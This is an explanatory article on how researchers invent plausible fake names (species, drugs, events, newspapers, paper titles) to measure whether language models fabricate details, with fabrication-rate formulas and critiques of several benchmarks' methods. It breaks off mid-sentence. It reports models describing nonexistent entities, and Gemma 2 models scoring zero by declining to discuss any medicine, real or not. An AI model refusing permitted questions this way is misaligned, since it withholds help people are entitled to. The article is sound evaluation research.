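# Inventing Plausible Names and Titles to Test Whether Language Models Fabricate

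## What a made-up name is for in a fabrication test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have information about the subject. When a user asks about a minor painter or a rare disease, the reply may contain a birthplace or a dosage that no source supports. Researchers call this hallucination. Measuring it is laborious because someone has to check each statement in a reply against the facts.

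A tester can avoid this labour by inventing an entity, which may be a person, species, drug, event, work or product, and asking the model about it by name. If the model describes the entity anyway, the description has no possible source. Giving details about an invented entity as if it were real is called fabrication.

### One question and two replies

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) put thousands of such questions to 13 language models in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. One reads "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." *Penapis* is a real genus of bees, and *lusitanica*, a Latin adjective meaning roughly "Portuguese", occurs in the names of many real species. No animal is called *Penapis lusitanica*; the testers made the name by shuffling words from real names.

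Suppose a model replies that *Penapis lusitanica* is a small solitary bee of southern Portugal, about 8 millimetres long, which nests in sandy soil and flies from April to June. The species name is made up, so these details are fabricated. Now suppose the model instead replies that *Penapis* is a genus of bees but that it has no record of a species called *lusitanica*, and asks where the user found the name. This reply is an abstention, which is any answer that calls the thing unknown, expresses doubt that it exists, or asks what the user means.

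Real replies are messier than these two. When Bang and colleagues asked about an invented plant, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model called it "a flowering plant native to Mexico", then added that this was about all it could "confidently provide". The hedge sounds honest, but the model still made up a native country for the plant.

A reply can also express doubt about an invented entity and still contain false details. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a larger benchmark of more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, print several models' replies to a question about the location of the "Delta Air train crash". Google's Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B first doubted that the event was well documented, then described a train derailment that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017. Jung and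 Gonen read 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false or nonexistent details about related subjects in 11 of them. An abstention therefore shows only that the model did not treat the invented entity as real.

### The fabrication rate

The fabrication rate is the share of questions about invented entities that a model answers as if they were real. For $N$ questions with replies $r_1, \dots, r_N$, it is

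$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \text{ does not abstain}]$$

where the term after the sum is 1 for a reply that does not abstain and 0 for one that does. Jung and Gonen call this quantity the hallucination rate, and Bang and colleagues call it the false acceptance rate.

If a model is tested on 20 invented animals and describes 13 of them, its fabrication rate is 13/20, or 65%. The other 7 responses, 4 saying "I don't know" and 3 requesting more context, count equally as abstentions. The rate measures how often the model fabricates but not how much, since a single false sentence about an invented bee counts the same as a page on its mating habits.

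Bang and colleagues tested models with 2,000 invented animals. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a fabrication rate of 68.22%, compared with 10.88% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 93.38% for Mistral 7B, a small model. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence about the test than about current models. The spread in rates makes the test useful because it separates models that look alike in ordinary conversation.

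The wording of the question matters too. "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists, whereas "Is X a real term?" does not. Jung and Gonen tried both on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. With invented technical terms, its fabrication rate was 2.83% when they asked whether the term was real and 35.00% when they asked what it meant. With invented events and other named entities, the rates were nearly the same (29.33% and 28.59%), so asking directly whether something exists does not always reduce fabrication. A fabrication rate is hard to interpret without the question that produced it.

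### Why nonexistence makes scoring simple

An invented name saves much of the checking that a test on real subjects requires. To check long answers about topics in Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues had to break every reply into single claims, search Wikipedia for passages relevant to each claim, and have a language model decide whether the passages supported it. This method agreed with human checkers on 76.8% of claims. In 15.4% of cases, the search failed to find relevant evidence, some of which was in Wikipedia.

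Using an invented entity removes nearly all of that work. Any specific detail about the entity is unfounded, so the scorer doesn't need an answer key or evidence and only has to decide whether the reply treats the entity as real. The same researchers gave that decision to a second language model, the "judge", and compared its verdicts with human ones on 440 replies. The verdicts agreed 94.77% of the time, which is much better than 76.8%, but a judge that errs on one reply in twenty can still obscure a small difference between two models.

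The test is so simple that a model can get a perfect score by refusing to discuss anything, so a low fabrication rate is impressive only if the model still answers questions about real names. Google's Gemma 2 models have a fabrication rate of 0.00% on the invented medicines in this test because they declined to give information about any medicine, real or not. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked some of their models about common real things. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most often on invented names, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their good score came from a general reluctance to answer.

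### What the name has to be like

All of this rests on the name. A bad one still yields a percentage, but the percentage then measures something else.

1. It must refer to nothing. Shuffled names can land on a real thing by accident. Take *Bombus* from *Bombus pascuorum*, a bumblebee, and *terrestris* from *Lumbricus terrestris*, the common earthworm, and you have *Bombus terrestris*, one of Europe's most familiar bumblebees. A model that described it correctly would go down as a fabricator. Testers therefore search for every candidate first, in a database of species or medicines, in a large corpus of text, or on the web. They discard whatever turns up.

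2. It must look like a name of its kind. This quality is plausibility, and "Hama Battle of Fort", which Jung and Gonen's generator produced, lacks it. The words belong to military history but no historian would put them in that order. If a model balks at it, the broken grammar may be the whole reason, and the tester has learned little about how the model would treat a well-formed battle that never took place.

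3. It must seem to pick out one particular thing. This is specificity, and the same paper gives "purple vegetable" as a phrase without it. A model that responds by talking about aubergines and red cabbage has fabricated nothing. It has read a general description as a general description.

4. It must not contain the answer. Among the invented exhibitions in Jung and Gonen's benchmark is the "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show", and one of their standard questions is where an event took place. "London" is a fair reading of the name. Counting it as fabrication penalises the model for paying attention.

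Their published rates are some evidence that this matters, but not conclusive. All six models they ran on the full benchmark answered "where" questions more often than "when" questions about invented shows and exhibitions. For Qwen 3 8B, the rates were 23.52% and 10.01%. On invented medical terms, which rarely include a place, the same model's gap nearly vanished (4.47% and 3.75%), as expected if the exhibition names gave away their locations. But Mistral 7B showed almost as wide a gap on the medical terms (49.02% and 34.00%) as on the shows (31.33% and 12.39%), so place names in the invented titles can't explain the whole gap.

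5. It must differ from the other names in the set. *Penapis lusitanica* is a reasonable test item. Two thousand items running *Penapis gallica*, *Penapis britannica* and so on would be close to one item asked two thousand times, since a model that knew the genus well could dismiss them all on the same grounds. The kind of thing has to vary as well. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a fabrication rate of 21.83% on invented medicines and 91.42% on invented bacteria. A tester who had used only medicines would have thought the model fairly careful, and one who had used only bacteria would have thought it hopeless.

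The requirements for a made-up name conflict. The easiest way to make a name look specific is to include real information, such as a city or a trade, but a model can repeat that information without fabricating anything. Making a name odd is the easiest way to guarantee that it refers to nothing, but odd names are easier to doubt. Much of the skill in building these tests is finding names that meet one requirement without failing another.

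### The same trick on people

Survey researchers were asking people about nonexistent things long before language models existed. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the evidence that people voice opinions they do not really hold, lists studies going back to 1946. In the best known, from 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked area residents about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", and 33% took a side on it. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first explicitly offered a no-opinion option. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, a follow-up with three made-up issues, attributed such answers largely to the pressure of being interviewed, and Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found a significant minority of the British public willing to judge policies that did not exist.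 The act's name is convincing because it is dull, with the form of any statute and hardly any content. A name with more content invites inference, as when Americans supported the real but obscure Monetary Control Act because they thought it was a measure against inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, had people rate their familiarity with 150 items, of which 3 in every 15 were "foils", nonexistent items designed to look like plausible members of the same category. On the physics page of this Over-Claiming Questionnaire, "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax" stand among asteroids, photons and plate tectonics. The real items let the researchers distinguish knowledge from overclaiming, and a fabrication test needs the same safeguard against a model that refuses everything. The researchers also suspected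 that "cholarine" drew claims of familiarity from people who half-remembered chlorine, and that some took it for a misprint. People filling in the questionnaire can only give a number, whereas a language model can say that it suspects a misprint, which Jung and Gonen's judge would count as abstaining.

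## Recombining parts of real names

The easiest way to make a convincing fake name is to recombine parts of real ones, as with *Penapis lusitanica*. The parts may be whole words, fragments of words, or a person's first name and surname. Fragments tend to produce odd-looking names, but the harder problem to fix is that whole words carry over real information.

### Swapping whole words

Species names are well suited to recombination because they all have the same two-word form. The first word is the genus, which groups close relatives, and the second is the epithet, which identifies one species within the genus. The same epithet can appear in hundreds of genera, so almost any genus followed by almost any epithet has roughly the right form.

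Bang and colleagues took the names of animals, plants and bacteria from the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), an open database of more than 145,000 records. For medicines they used a public list of 250,000 products. Their program swaps words between names within a domain, then checks that each new name isn't in the source the words came from. They made 2,000 names in each of the four domains and put them into ten question wordings.

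Recombining parts of real names gives testers a nearly endless supply of fakes. With 1,000 genera and 1,000 epithets, a tester has a million possible pairs, and only a tiny fraction of them are real species. A large supply is useful because a fixed list of fakes eventually ends up online, where later models train on it and may learn to recognise the names. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing new names for each evaluation. The models' ranking was consistent across three runs, so which names are drawn doesn't seem to matter much.

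Large sets also give precise rates. If a model's true fabrication rate is $p$ and the tester asks about $N$ unrelated names, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a rate near 50%, this comes to about 1 percentage point with 2,000 names and about 7 points with 50.

Checking a shuffled name against ITIS, the database it came from, is fast and spares the tester a web search, but this lookup is the method's weak point. Biologists have named well over a million species, and ITIS does not include them all, so a name missing from it may still belong to a real beetle. The risk is highest when a large genus is paired with a common epithet, since a genus of several hundred species may well include an *orientalis*. A second lookup in a fuller catalogue would catch many of these real names.

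Medicines raise a different problem because their names have no fixed two-part structure, and one word can identify the product. If a shuffle kept the antibiotic brand name "Augmentin" and changed only the words after it, the new name could be missing from the list of 250,000 and still refer to a real drug.

### Joining parts of words

Combining parts of different words produces words that nobody has used before. To build *ALCUNA*, a test of how language models handle new knowledge, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) did this with the names of organisms in the Encyclopedia of Life, an online catalogue of species. They chose a group of related organisms and split their names into subwords, the short strings of letters into which language models divide text. The invented name takes its first subword from one relative, its second from another, and so on. For example, "Alpaca" and "Vicuna" give "Alcuna".

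They combine parts of names from related species because newly discovered creatures often share a prefix or suffix with their relatives. But a subword is a string that is convenient for the model's software. It need not be a meaningful part of a word, and two models may split the same name in different places.

Jung and Gonen look for affixes instead, the recurring beginnings and endings of words. Their procedure for technical terms has five steps.

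1. Take a set of real terms, such as medical or legal ones. From every word, collect each string of letters that begins it and each string that ends it, leaving out single letters. Keep the strings that occur more than three times in the set.
2. Add the lists of English prefixes and suffixes from Wiktionary, the collaborative online dictionary.
3. Split each word at the longest prefix or suffix that matches.
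4. Join the first segment of one word to the last segment of another.
5. Put these blended words into a pool with the original words. Then take a real term of at most four words and replace half of its words with words from the pool.

Their example starts from "enteric", which means "of the intestines", and "macromolecule". Suppose the set of real terms contains "enteritis", "enteropathy" and "enterocolitis" as well. Then "enter" begins four words and stays on the list, while "enteri" begins only two and drops out. The longest match in "enteric" is therefore "enter", so the word is cut into "enter" and "ic". "Macromolecule" is cut into "macro" and "molecule". Joining "enter" to "molecule" gives "entermolecule".

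The program then inserts "entermolecule" into a real term, replacing half of the term's words, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Each seed term yields two variants, one with its first half replaced and one with its last half replaced. The other variant here would keep "nuclear" and replace "chemistry".

Step 4 can pair every word with every other, so 10,000 source words would allow about 100 million blends, but Jung and Gonen cap the number. Because the pool also includes ordinary words, many of the finished terms contain no coined word. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" joins the names of a real drug and a real skin complaint, whereas "convulorrhea" is a blend.

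The rule works on letters alone, so it can miss how medical words are normally formed. Medical English usually puts an "o" after "enter" when a consonant follows, as in "enterovirus" and "enterocyte", so a doctor would more likely have coined "enteromolecule" than "entermolecule". Without the "o", the first half looks like the English verb "enter". A threshold of three is also low for a set with thousands of terms, so strings that recur by chance will pass it along with true affixes.

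The method produced 36,901 terms, about 77% of them from a single dataset of spelled-out medical abbreviations, 16% from science glossaries and 2% from a list of legal terms. An average over all the terms therefore mostly reflects the medical ones. For closer comparisons, Jung and Gonen drew a smaller set with 500 medical terms, 500 scientific and 60 legal.

Jung and Gonen check nonexistence more widely than Bang and colleagues do, by searching for each term in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They try four patterns of capitals and discard any term with a match. But an exact search shows only that those words don't appear in that order in the collection. Levamisole, a drug used against parasitic worms, can cause skin reactions. A page about "levamisole-induced dermatitis" would not match "levamisole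 dermatitis", although it describes what most doctors would take the invented term to mean. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some real concepts may remain among their terms, and that the collection stops in 2023 and so misses newer terms.

### Pairing first names and surnames

Personal names seem the easiest to invent this way. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models pairs of conflicting facts, attributed them to different kinds of source, such as a newspaper or a private person, and measured which source each model favoured. The sources had to be fictional because a model's view of a real newspaper or person would have affected the result.

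For the private persons, they sampled from the 200 most frequent first names and surnames in US government records from 1945 to 2007, with equal numbers of male and female names. They excluded any combination that had an English Wikipedia page. One invented person is called Natalie Kennedy.

This works for a study of trust, where the name only has to suggest an ordinary person. It would work badly in a fabrication test, because there are certainly real Natalie Kennedys. If a share $p_f$ of a population of $N$ people has the first name and a share $p_s$ has the surname, and the two are independent, the expected number of people with both is

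$$N \times p_f \times p_s$$

Suppose one American in 1,000 is called Natalie and one in 2,000 is called Kennedy. In a population of 340 million, about 170 people would be called Natalie Kennedy. The Wikipedia check catches only the famous ones. A model may describe some of the others, such as teachers or estate agents, correctly because their web pages were in its training data. If it invents a criminal record instead, it attaches a false claim to a name that real people have. To avoid such privacy problems, Jung and Gonen excluded people when they drew names from PopQA, an existing set of questions about obscure subjects.

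Rarer names make a match with a real person less likely. If only one person in 100,000 has the first name and one in 100,000 has the surname, the expected number of matches falls to 0.03. But parents' choice of first name depends on the family's language and background, which the formula leaves out. Two rare Polish names will therefore occur together more often than it predicts, while an Icelandic first name with a Vietnamese surname will occur less often and also look slightly strange.

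A tester could instead keep the common name and add a description that fits only one person, such as "Natalie Kennedy, who won the Tasmanian chess championship in 1987". The tester could then check the list of winners to see whether she exists. Schuster and colleagues could avoid real names more easily because they were inventing social media users, whose names join a random adjective and noun to four digits, as in "@GrantedMortal7505". Each pair of words allows 10,000 endings, so a match with a real account is unlikely, but the method would not work for an invented botanist or judge.

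### Four recipes for a bacterium

Each set described so far relies on one main method, so it is hard to tell how much the real parts of a name affect a model. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the real part in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a study of what models know about bacteria. They made 200 names, 50 with each of four methods. The sample names below come from the paper and the project's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*.

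| Recipe | Sample names | What the parts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field, Crimson Horizon, Silver Pine | Nothing about bacteria |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina*, *Luminaricella splendens* | Perhaps a spiral shape, from "-spira" |
| Real genus, invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum*, *Escherichia phantasmus* | The traits of the genus |
| Invented genus, real epithet | *Temporibacter coli*, *Pseudobacterium coli* | Life in the colon, from *coli* |

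According to the project's website, the names are absent from the main registries of bacterial names and from a large culture collection. The English pairs are a minimal test, since a model that accepts "Amber Field" as a bacterium will accept nearly any name. These pairs are fake only as names of bacteria. Silver pine, for example, is a real tree in New Zealand, so a tester who reused these names in a question that did not mention bacteria would have to check them again.

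The Latin-looking pairs are most usefully compared with the two half-real recipes, because all three produce names that look scientific. If a model accepts *Mycobacterium ferrum* more readily than *Solispira lumina*, the real genus is a likely cause. Another possible cause is that some invented parts suggest the name is fake, as *phantasmus* does by resembling "phantom". With 50 names per recipe, a gap of a few points for a single model is weak evidence of a real difference.

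The website says the set grows more realistic, ending with the half-real names, but it also places *Luminaricella splendens*, whose genus is invented, at the "serious end". A taxonomist may find a well-formed invented name more convincing than a famous genus with a silly epithet, so the order of the recipes should not be read as a measured scale.

The task also differs from the usual test. Münch and colleagues asked each model to rate the available knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, rather than to describe it. The model was to answer "NA" if the species was not real or it had no information, and any other rating counted as a hallucination. The longest version of the question, used for the main comparison, defined "limited" partly as having fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome. An invented species meets both conditions. The model should still answer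 "NA", as instructed, but "limited" is a much milder error than an invented habitat, particularly when the genus is real and the model knows something about it.

### Combinations nobody would coin

Joining parts of real names at random ignores their meaning. One of Jung and Gonen's scientific terms is "vibrator third palatalization", which combines a vibrating device with a sound change in the history of the Slavic languages. Species names can have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The epithet of the salmon louse, *Lepeophtheirus salmonis*, means "of the salmon", so joining it to the bee genus *Penapis* produces *Penapis salmonis*, a bee of the salmon.

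Invented species names can also contain errors in Latin grammar. An adjective used as an epithet must agree in gender with its genus, and the website's example of a wholly fictional species, *Pseudobacterium imaginarius*, breaks this rule. *Bacterium* is neuter, so the adjective should be *imaginarium*. A microbiologist would notice the error. It is unclear whether a language model would detect it, but one that did could reject the name as malformed without any information about whether the species exists.

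A tester can avoid the gender problem by using only epithets that are genitive nouns, such as *coli* and *salmonis*, because these keep the same form after any genus. Unfortunately, these epithets are often the most informative, since they commonly name a host, a body part or a person.

Testers can also reduce clashes of meaning by swapping words only between closely related organisms, as Yin, Huang and Wan do, so that bees receive the epithets of other bees. This makes the names more coherent but also more likely to exist, because an epithet that suits one bee has often been given to another.

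### Real parts carry real information

*Mycobacterium ferrum* is an invented species name that uses a real genus. *Mycobacterium* includes the tuberculosis bacterium, and its members are typically rod-shaped with a waxy cell wall. A microbiologist would expect a new member to have these features too, but a model that attributes them to *M. ferrum* is still giving details about a species that does not exist.

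Models appear to rely on the genus. When Münch and colleagues asked about real bacteria, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, correctly identified all eight species that require biosafety level 3, a high grade of laboratory containment. It also assigned level 3 to several species that need only level 1, including *Brucella cytisi*, which taxonomists had only recently moved to *Brucella* from another genus. Other members of *Brucella* are dangerous, and the researchers think the model judged this species by them.

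Claude claimed that the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* was native to Mexico, and it may have taken the country from the epithet. The epithet honours the botanist Townshend Brandegee, who collected in Baja California, and a number of real plants called *brandegeei* grow in Mexico. If so, the claim was still fabricated, but it was less arbitrary than picking a country at random.

*What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret the parts of drug names, provides more direct evidence. It examined 70 answers that had treated fictitious drugs as real. Two annotators, one with a medical background, tried to trace each claim to a real drug. In 31% of the answers, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 47% mixed claims that were true of real drugs with made-up claims, and 21% had no traceable claims. The model had often taken the fictitious drug's name as another name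 for a real drug and transferred that drug's properties. The sample is small and includes only answers that were already wrong, so it can't show how often models fabricate, but it suggests that many of these errors are closer to mistaken identity than to pure invention.

Recombined names complicate the scoring because they invite replies like "The name suggests a bee from Portugal". Jung and Gonen count taking a term apart to make a reasonable guess as a form of abstention, while Bang and colleagues treat giving any information about the invented thing as a sign that the model believes it exists. The same reply could therefore lower the fabrication rate in one benchmark and raise it in the other.

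Asking for details that can't be inferred from a name removes some of the ambiguity. A model could infer the shape of *Mycobacterium ferrum* from the genus and where *Temporibacter coli* lives from the epithet, but neither name indicates who first described the species or in what year. If a model supplies a biologist and a date, it could not have worked them out from the parts of the name.

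## Filling templates to make titles and event names

The names of events, institutions and written works are often partly formulaic. In "Geneva International Music Competition", the last three words give the kind of event, and many other cities could replace "Geneva". A tester can turn such a name into a template by keeping the fixed words and leaving a slot for the rest. Putting a different city in the slot gives a familiar-sounding name for a competition that has never been held.

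Random shuffling works tolerably for two-word species names but would garble these longer ones. Swapping words between the Geneva competition and a conference called "Computational Methods in Systems Biology" could produce "Computational International in Music Competition". A template avoids this by keeping the fixed words in place, but the tester first has to work out which words are fixed and which can be replaced.

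### Finding the pattern by counting

Jung and Gonen based this decision on word frequency. They assumed that strings of words which recur throughout a category form its patterns, and that rarer words identify the individual event. Their main source was 300,000 event names of 841 types from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted these into categories such as festivals, conferences and elections, then added disasters, accidents and historical events. They took a last category, creative works and places, from PopQA.

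One of the invented conferences is "Methods in Intelligent Human". To make it, the program lists every two-word and three-word string in the real conference names. It ignores capitals and replaces each number with a placeholder, so the names of the 2022 and 2026 Winter Olympics become identical. Jung and Gonen do this to stop long-running series from dominating the counts. The program keeps strings that occur more often than a threshold, which depends on the size of the category and never exceeds 30. It drops strings containing only numbers and stopwords, which are very common words such as "of" and "the", but keeps "Methods in" because "methods" is not a stopword.

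A second pass collects the fillers, which are single words or short strings, such as "Intelligent Human", that occur less often than the patterns but more often than a lower limit. It excludes anything that contains a number or a stopword, and any single word that already appears in a pattern.

The program then joins the two. If a pattern begins or ends with an article or a preposition, the filler goes at that end. For example, "Methods in" ends with a preposition, so "Intelligent Human" follows it. The same rule produces "Battle for Wagner" and "Octave of Florian" (an octave is an eight-day church celebration). Otherwise, the program attaches a filler to each side with a probability of 30%. It replaces the digit placeholders with random digits and uses each pattern 20 times. A search of Dolma then removes any name that already occurs there, as with the technical terms.

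The categories in Jung and Gonen's table add up to 25,510 entities, but their text gives 25,890. The smaller figure is probably right, because adding it to the 36,901 terms gives the benchmark's stated total of 62,411.

Using each pattern 20 times makes the set less varied than its size suggests. The 300 natural disasters, for example, could come from as few as 15 patterns. The standard error in the last section assumed unrelated names, and twenty names built on "Tropical depression" are plainly related. If each pattern supplies $m$ names, and a model's replies to names with the same pattern have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ names are worth only about

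$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated ones. With 20 names per pattern and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 disasters would be worth about 103. Adding new patterns would therefore help more than adding new fillers.

### Fragments, wrong sides and impossible events

"Methods in Intelligent Human" follows every rule but looks unfinished. The filler probably comes from a conference on "intelligent human computer interaction", with the end missing. "Delta Air train crash" has the same fault, because "Delta Air" is "Delta Air Lines" without its last word. The program could have caught both by checking which word follows each filler in the real names. If it is nearly always the same word, the filler is a fragment and should include that word. The event would then become "Delta Air Lines train crash", which uses the company's full name but still pairs an airline with a train crash.

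In "Hama Battle of Fort", the filler is on the wrong side. The pattern "Battle of Fort" comes from names like "Battle of Fort Sumter". Neither "Battle" nor "Fort" is an article or a preposition, so the 30% rule applied, and the program put "Hama", a city in Syria, in front. To prevent this, the program could record which side of the pattern the other words are on in real names. "Battle of Fort" almost always has another word after it, so the program would produce "Battle of Fort Hama", which could pass for a real battle.

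The same rule would turn "Ava Tropical depression" into "Tropical Depression Ava", but the name also resembles that of a real storm, which is a worse problem than its word order. Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. If a model describes that storm, it has made sense of a scrambled name, and it would be unfair to call the reply a fabrication. The odd word order may also have helped the name pass the exact-match search of Dolma. Grammatical names can resemble real events too. "Battle for Wagner" could be taken to mean the Union attacks on Fort Wagner, South Carolina, in 1863.

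In "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", the filler correctly follows the article that ends the pattern, but a shooting championship has no triathlon. In real names of this form, such as "triathlon at the 2012 Summer Olympics", the slot holds a multi-sport event, whereas Jung and Gonen's program accepts any filler from the sports category. A stricter program would accept only fillers that follow "at the" in the real name of some sport's competition. That would probably exclude "Shooting Championships" and allow "Island Games". However, the Island Games do have a triathlon. A better fit makes a real name more likely, as it does when bees are given the epithets of other bees, so a stricter rule requires a more careful search for existing names afterwards.

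The random digits can also make a name implausible. A four-digit number must start with 1 or 2, and a leading 2 must be followed by 0, 1 or 2, so the possible years run from 1000 to 2299. If the program picks each permitted digit equally often, about 40% of the years fall before 1800 and about 45% after 2026. A model needs little ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge to reject a film festival held in 1312, because the date alone is implausible. Drawing years from the range found in the category would solve this.

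Many of the names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", could plausibly appear in a newspaper, although human raters found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones. Others are garbled, such as "You Are My Heart Places" and "Rock The Great Crime", which are among the invented creative works and places. When asked what an entity in this group was, Qwen 3 8B had a fabrication rate of 3.40%, well below its average of 14.12% for that question. Gemma 3 12B, another 2025 model, had a rate of 94.33%, above its average of 86.67%. The garbled titles may have reduced fabrication in one model and not the other, but songs and places also differ from elections and conferences in ways unrelated to grammar, so it is hard to tell how much the bad names distort the results.

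### Marking the slot first

Schuster and colleagues avoided most of these faults by deciding in advance what the slot should hold. To invent newspapers for their study of which sources models trust, they collected US newspaper names from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They used language software to replace every place name with a marker, then counted strings of two to four words. From the 150 most frequent, they removed duplicates and kept 59 templates, such as "The [place] Herald". The marker shows where the filler goes and what kind of word it should be.

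Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *NeoQA* to test whether models answer from the articles they are given or from memory. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 15 series of fictional news events, with fictional people, organisations and places, and compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. Filling newspaper templates with the fictional places produced the "Arvenholm Examiner", the "Melvidra News Press" and the "Hearthview District Daily Sun".

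Schuster and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write templates for the names of government agencies, suited to each kind of subject. Facts about a person, for instance, could come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". These templates are quick to produce, but unlike the newspaper templates, they come without a count of how often real institutions use them. An American would more likely get a birth certificate from an office of vital records than from a civil registry. That difference would matter in a test about invented agencies in Ohio, though it hardly matters in a fictional country.

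Schuster and colleagues also checked whether the templates conveyed the intended type of source. They showed each of their 13 models 25 invented names of each kind and asked whether the source was a government body, a newspaper, a social media user or a person. The models chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't show whether the models took the sources to be real, since a model can classify the "Arvenholm Examiner" as a newspaper and still have no record of it.

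Fictional places can make the results of a fabrication test hard to interpret. A model may decline to describe the "Arvenholm Examiner" because the newspaper is unfamiliar or because Arvenholm is. Using a real town removes the second explanation, but common templates can then produce the name of a real newspaper, because a great many American towns have had a "Herald" at some point. A tester who uses real towns should check each title in a directory that includes closed newspapers.

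In one experiment, Schuster and colleagues gave some newspapers the same location as the person or thing they reported on. Most models slightly favoured the local paper, although both the paper and the place were invented.

### Titles that give away their content

The title of an academic paper usually summarises its contents, whereas a novel called "The Orchard" could be about almost anything. An invented paper is therefore easy to discuss sensibly from its title alone.

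*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, July 2026) found some evidence of this. Its score, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that recognise a person or thing. Each model receives a name with a short description and may answer "unknown". A judge model gives credit only if the reply contains a true, specific fact that could not be guessed or taken from the description.

Li and Shi included 45 invented entities to find out what score a name could get by luck. The 41 people and artifacts averaged 0.01, with no group above 0.02, but the four papers averaged 0.06. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the papers' descriptive titles, such as one beginning "Curriculum Distillation Under Label Scarcity". A model can guess a plausible topic and venue from such a title, and the judge can't always refute the guess.

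This explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Four papers and 36 models make 144 replies, so a score of 0.06 means the judge wrongly credited eight or nine of them. One especially guessable title could account for all of these. Scores near zero also don't prove honesty, because a model that invents a whole career for a fictional founder gets the same zero as one that answers "unknown".

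In a fabrication test, such a guess could count against the model, as "London" could for the invented fashion show. The invented title refers to distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and to a shortage of labelled examples. A curriculum, in this field, is an order in which to present training examples, often from easy to hard. Four possible statements about the paper show where guessing ends:

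| Statement in the reply | Does the title support it? | Does it treat the paper as real? |
|---|---|---|
| The title suggests a way to train small models with few labels | Yes | No |
| The paper trains small models with few labels | Yes | Yes |
| It appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021 | Only the field | Yes |
| Its method raised accuracy by four points | No | Yes |

The first statement is a fair guess and the last two are fabricated. A model could reasonably say that NeurIPS would be a likely place for such a paper, but if it says the paper appeared there in 2021, it is reporting something that never happened.

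The second statement is harder to classify because it adds nothing to the title but presupposes that somebody wrote the paper. Jung and Gonen's judge would count it as fabrication, since it is instructed to check whether the model gives information about the thing as if it existed, without enough caveats. A tester could avoid choosing by reporting two rates, one for replies that treat the paper as real and another for those that add details the title could not supply. Li and Shi's rules for their judge would be a good starting point for the second rate, since they already exclude broad fields, generic praise and an employer that can be inferred from a name.

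Another remedy is to invent names that describe less. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025), a protocol that tests models with invented experts, agreements and concepts, includes both more and less descriptive names. A model could explain one invented physics concept, "non-local temporal coupling", fairly well from the words alone. But an invented ethics concept, "the Mercer-Higgins exception", contains only two surnames and the word "exception", so a model would have to make up any account of what it exempts.

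The "1887 Copenhagen Accords", from the same protocol, fall between the two. The name includes a city and a year but doesn't indicate who signed the accords or what the terms were.

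## Nonce words and letter-by-letter generation

"The Mercer-Higgins exception" describes very little, but it still contains two real surnames and an English word. A nonce word, which is a pronounceable string with no established meaning, contains neither. One example is "Staakess", the name Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave to an invented city in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

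Psychologists who study reading call such strings pseudowords and distinguish them from random strings that nobody would take for words, such as DZGLS, an example from *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023). In a common reading experiment, people see letter strings and decide as fast as they can whether each one is a word. If all the fakes resemble DZGLS, people only have to look for a vowel. A language model could take the same shortcut, so its refusal to describe "the city of Dzgls" would be little evidence of how it treats a name that could be real.

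Blends have the opposite problem, because readers can guess at a meaning from their parts. "Convulorrhea" is a new word, but "convul-" suggests convulsions and "-orrhea" a discharge. A nonce word should have no such parts, though in practice this is a matter of degree, because the usual way to make a string pronounceable is to copy letter patterns from real words, and some of those patterns mean something.

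### From letter counts to new names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted to know whether a language model's internal activity distinguishes true statements, false ones, and ones the model has no basis for judging. For the third kind, they needed sentences like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which neither name refers to anything. They made the names with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the last few.

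1. Collect real names of the kind wanted, such as cities.
2. Break each name into short strings of letters and count what follows each string.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Start a new name and keep drawing letters from these probabilities until the chain draws an ending.

The probability that $b$ follows $a$ is

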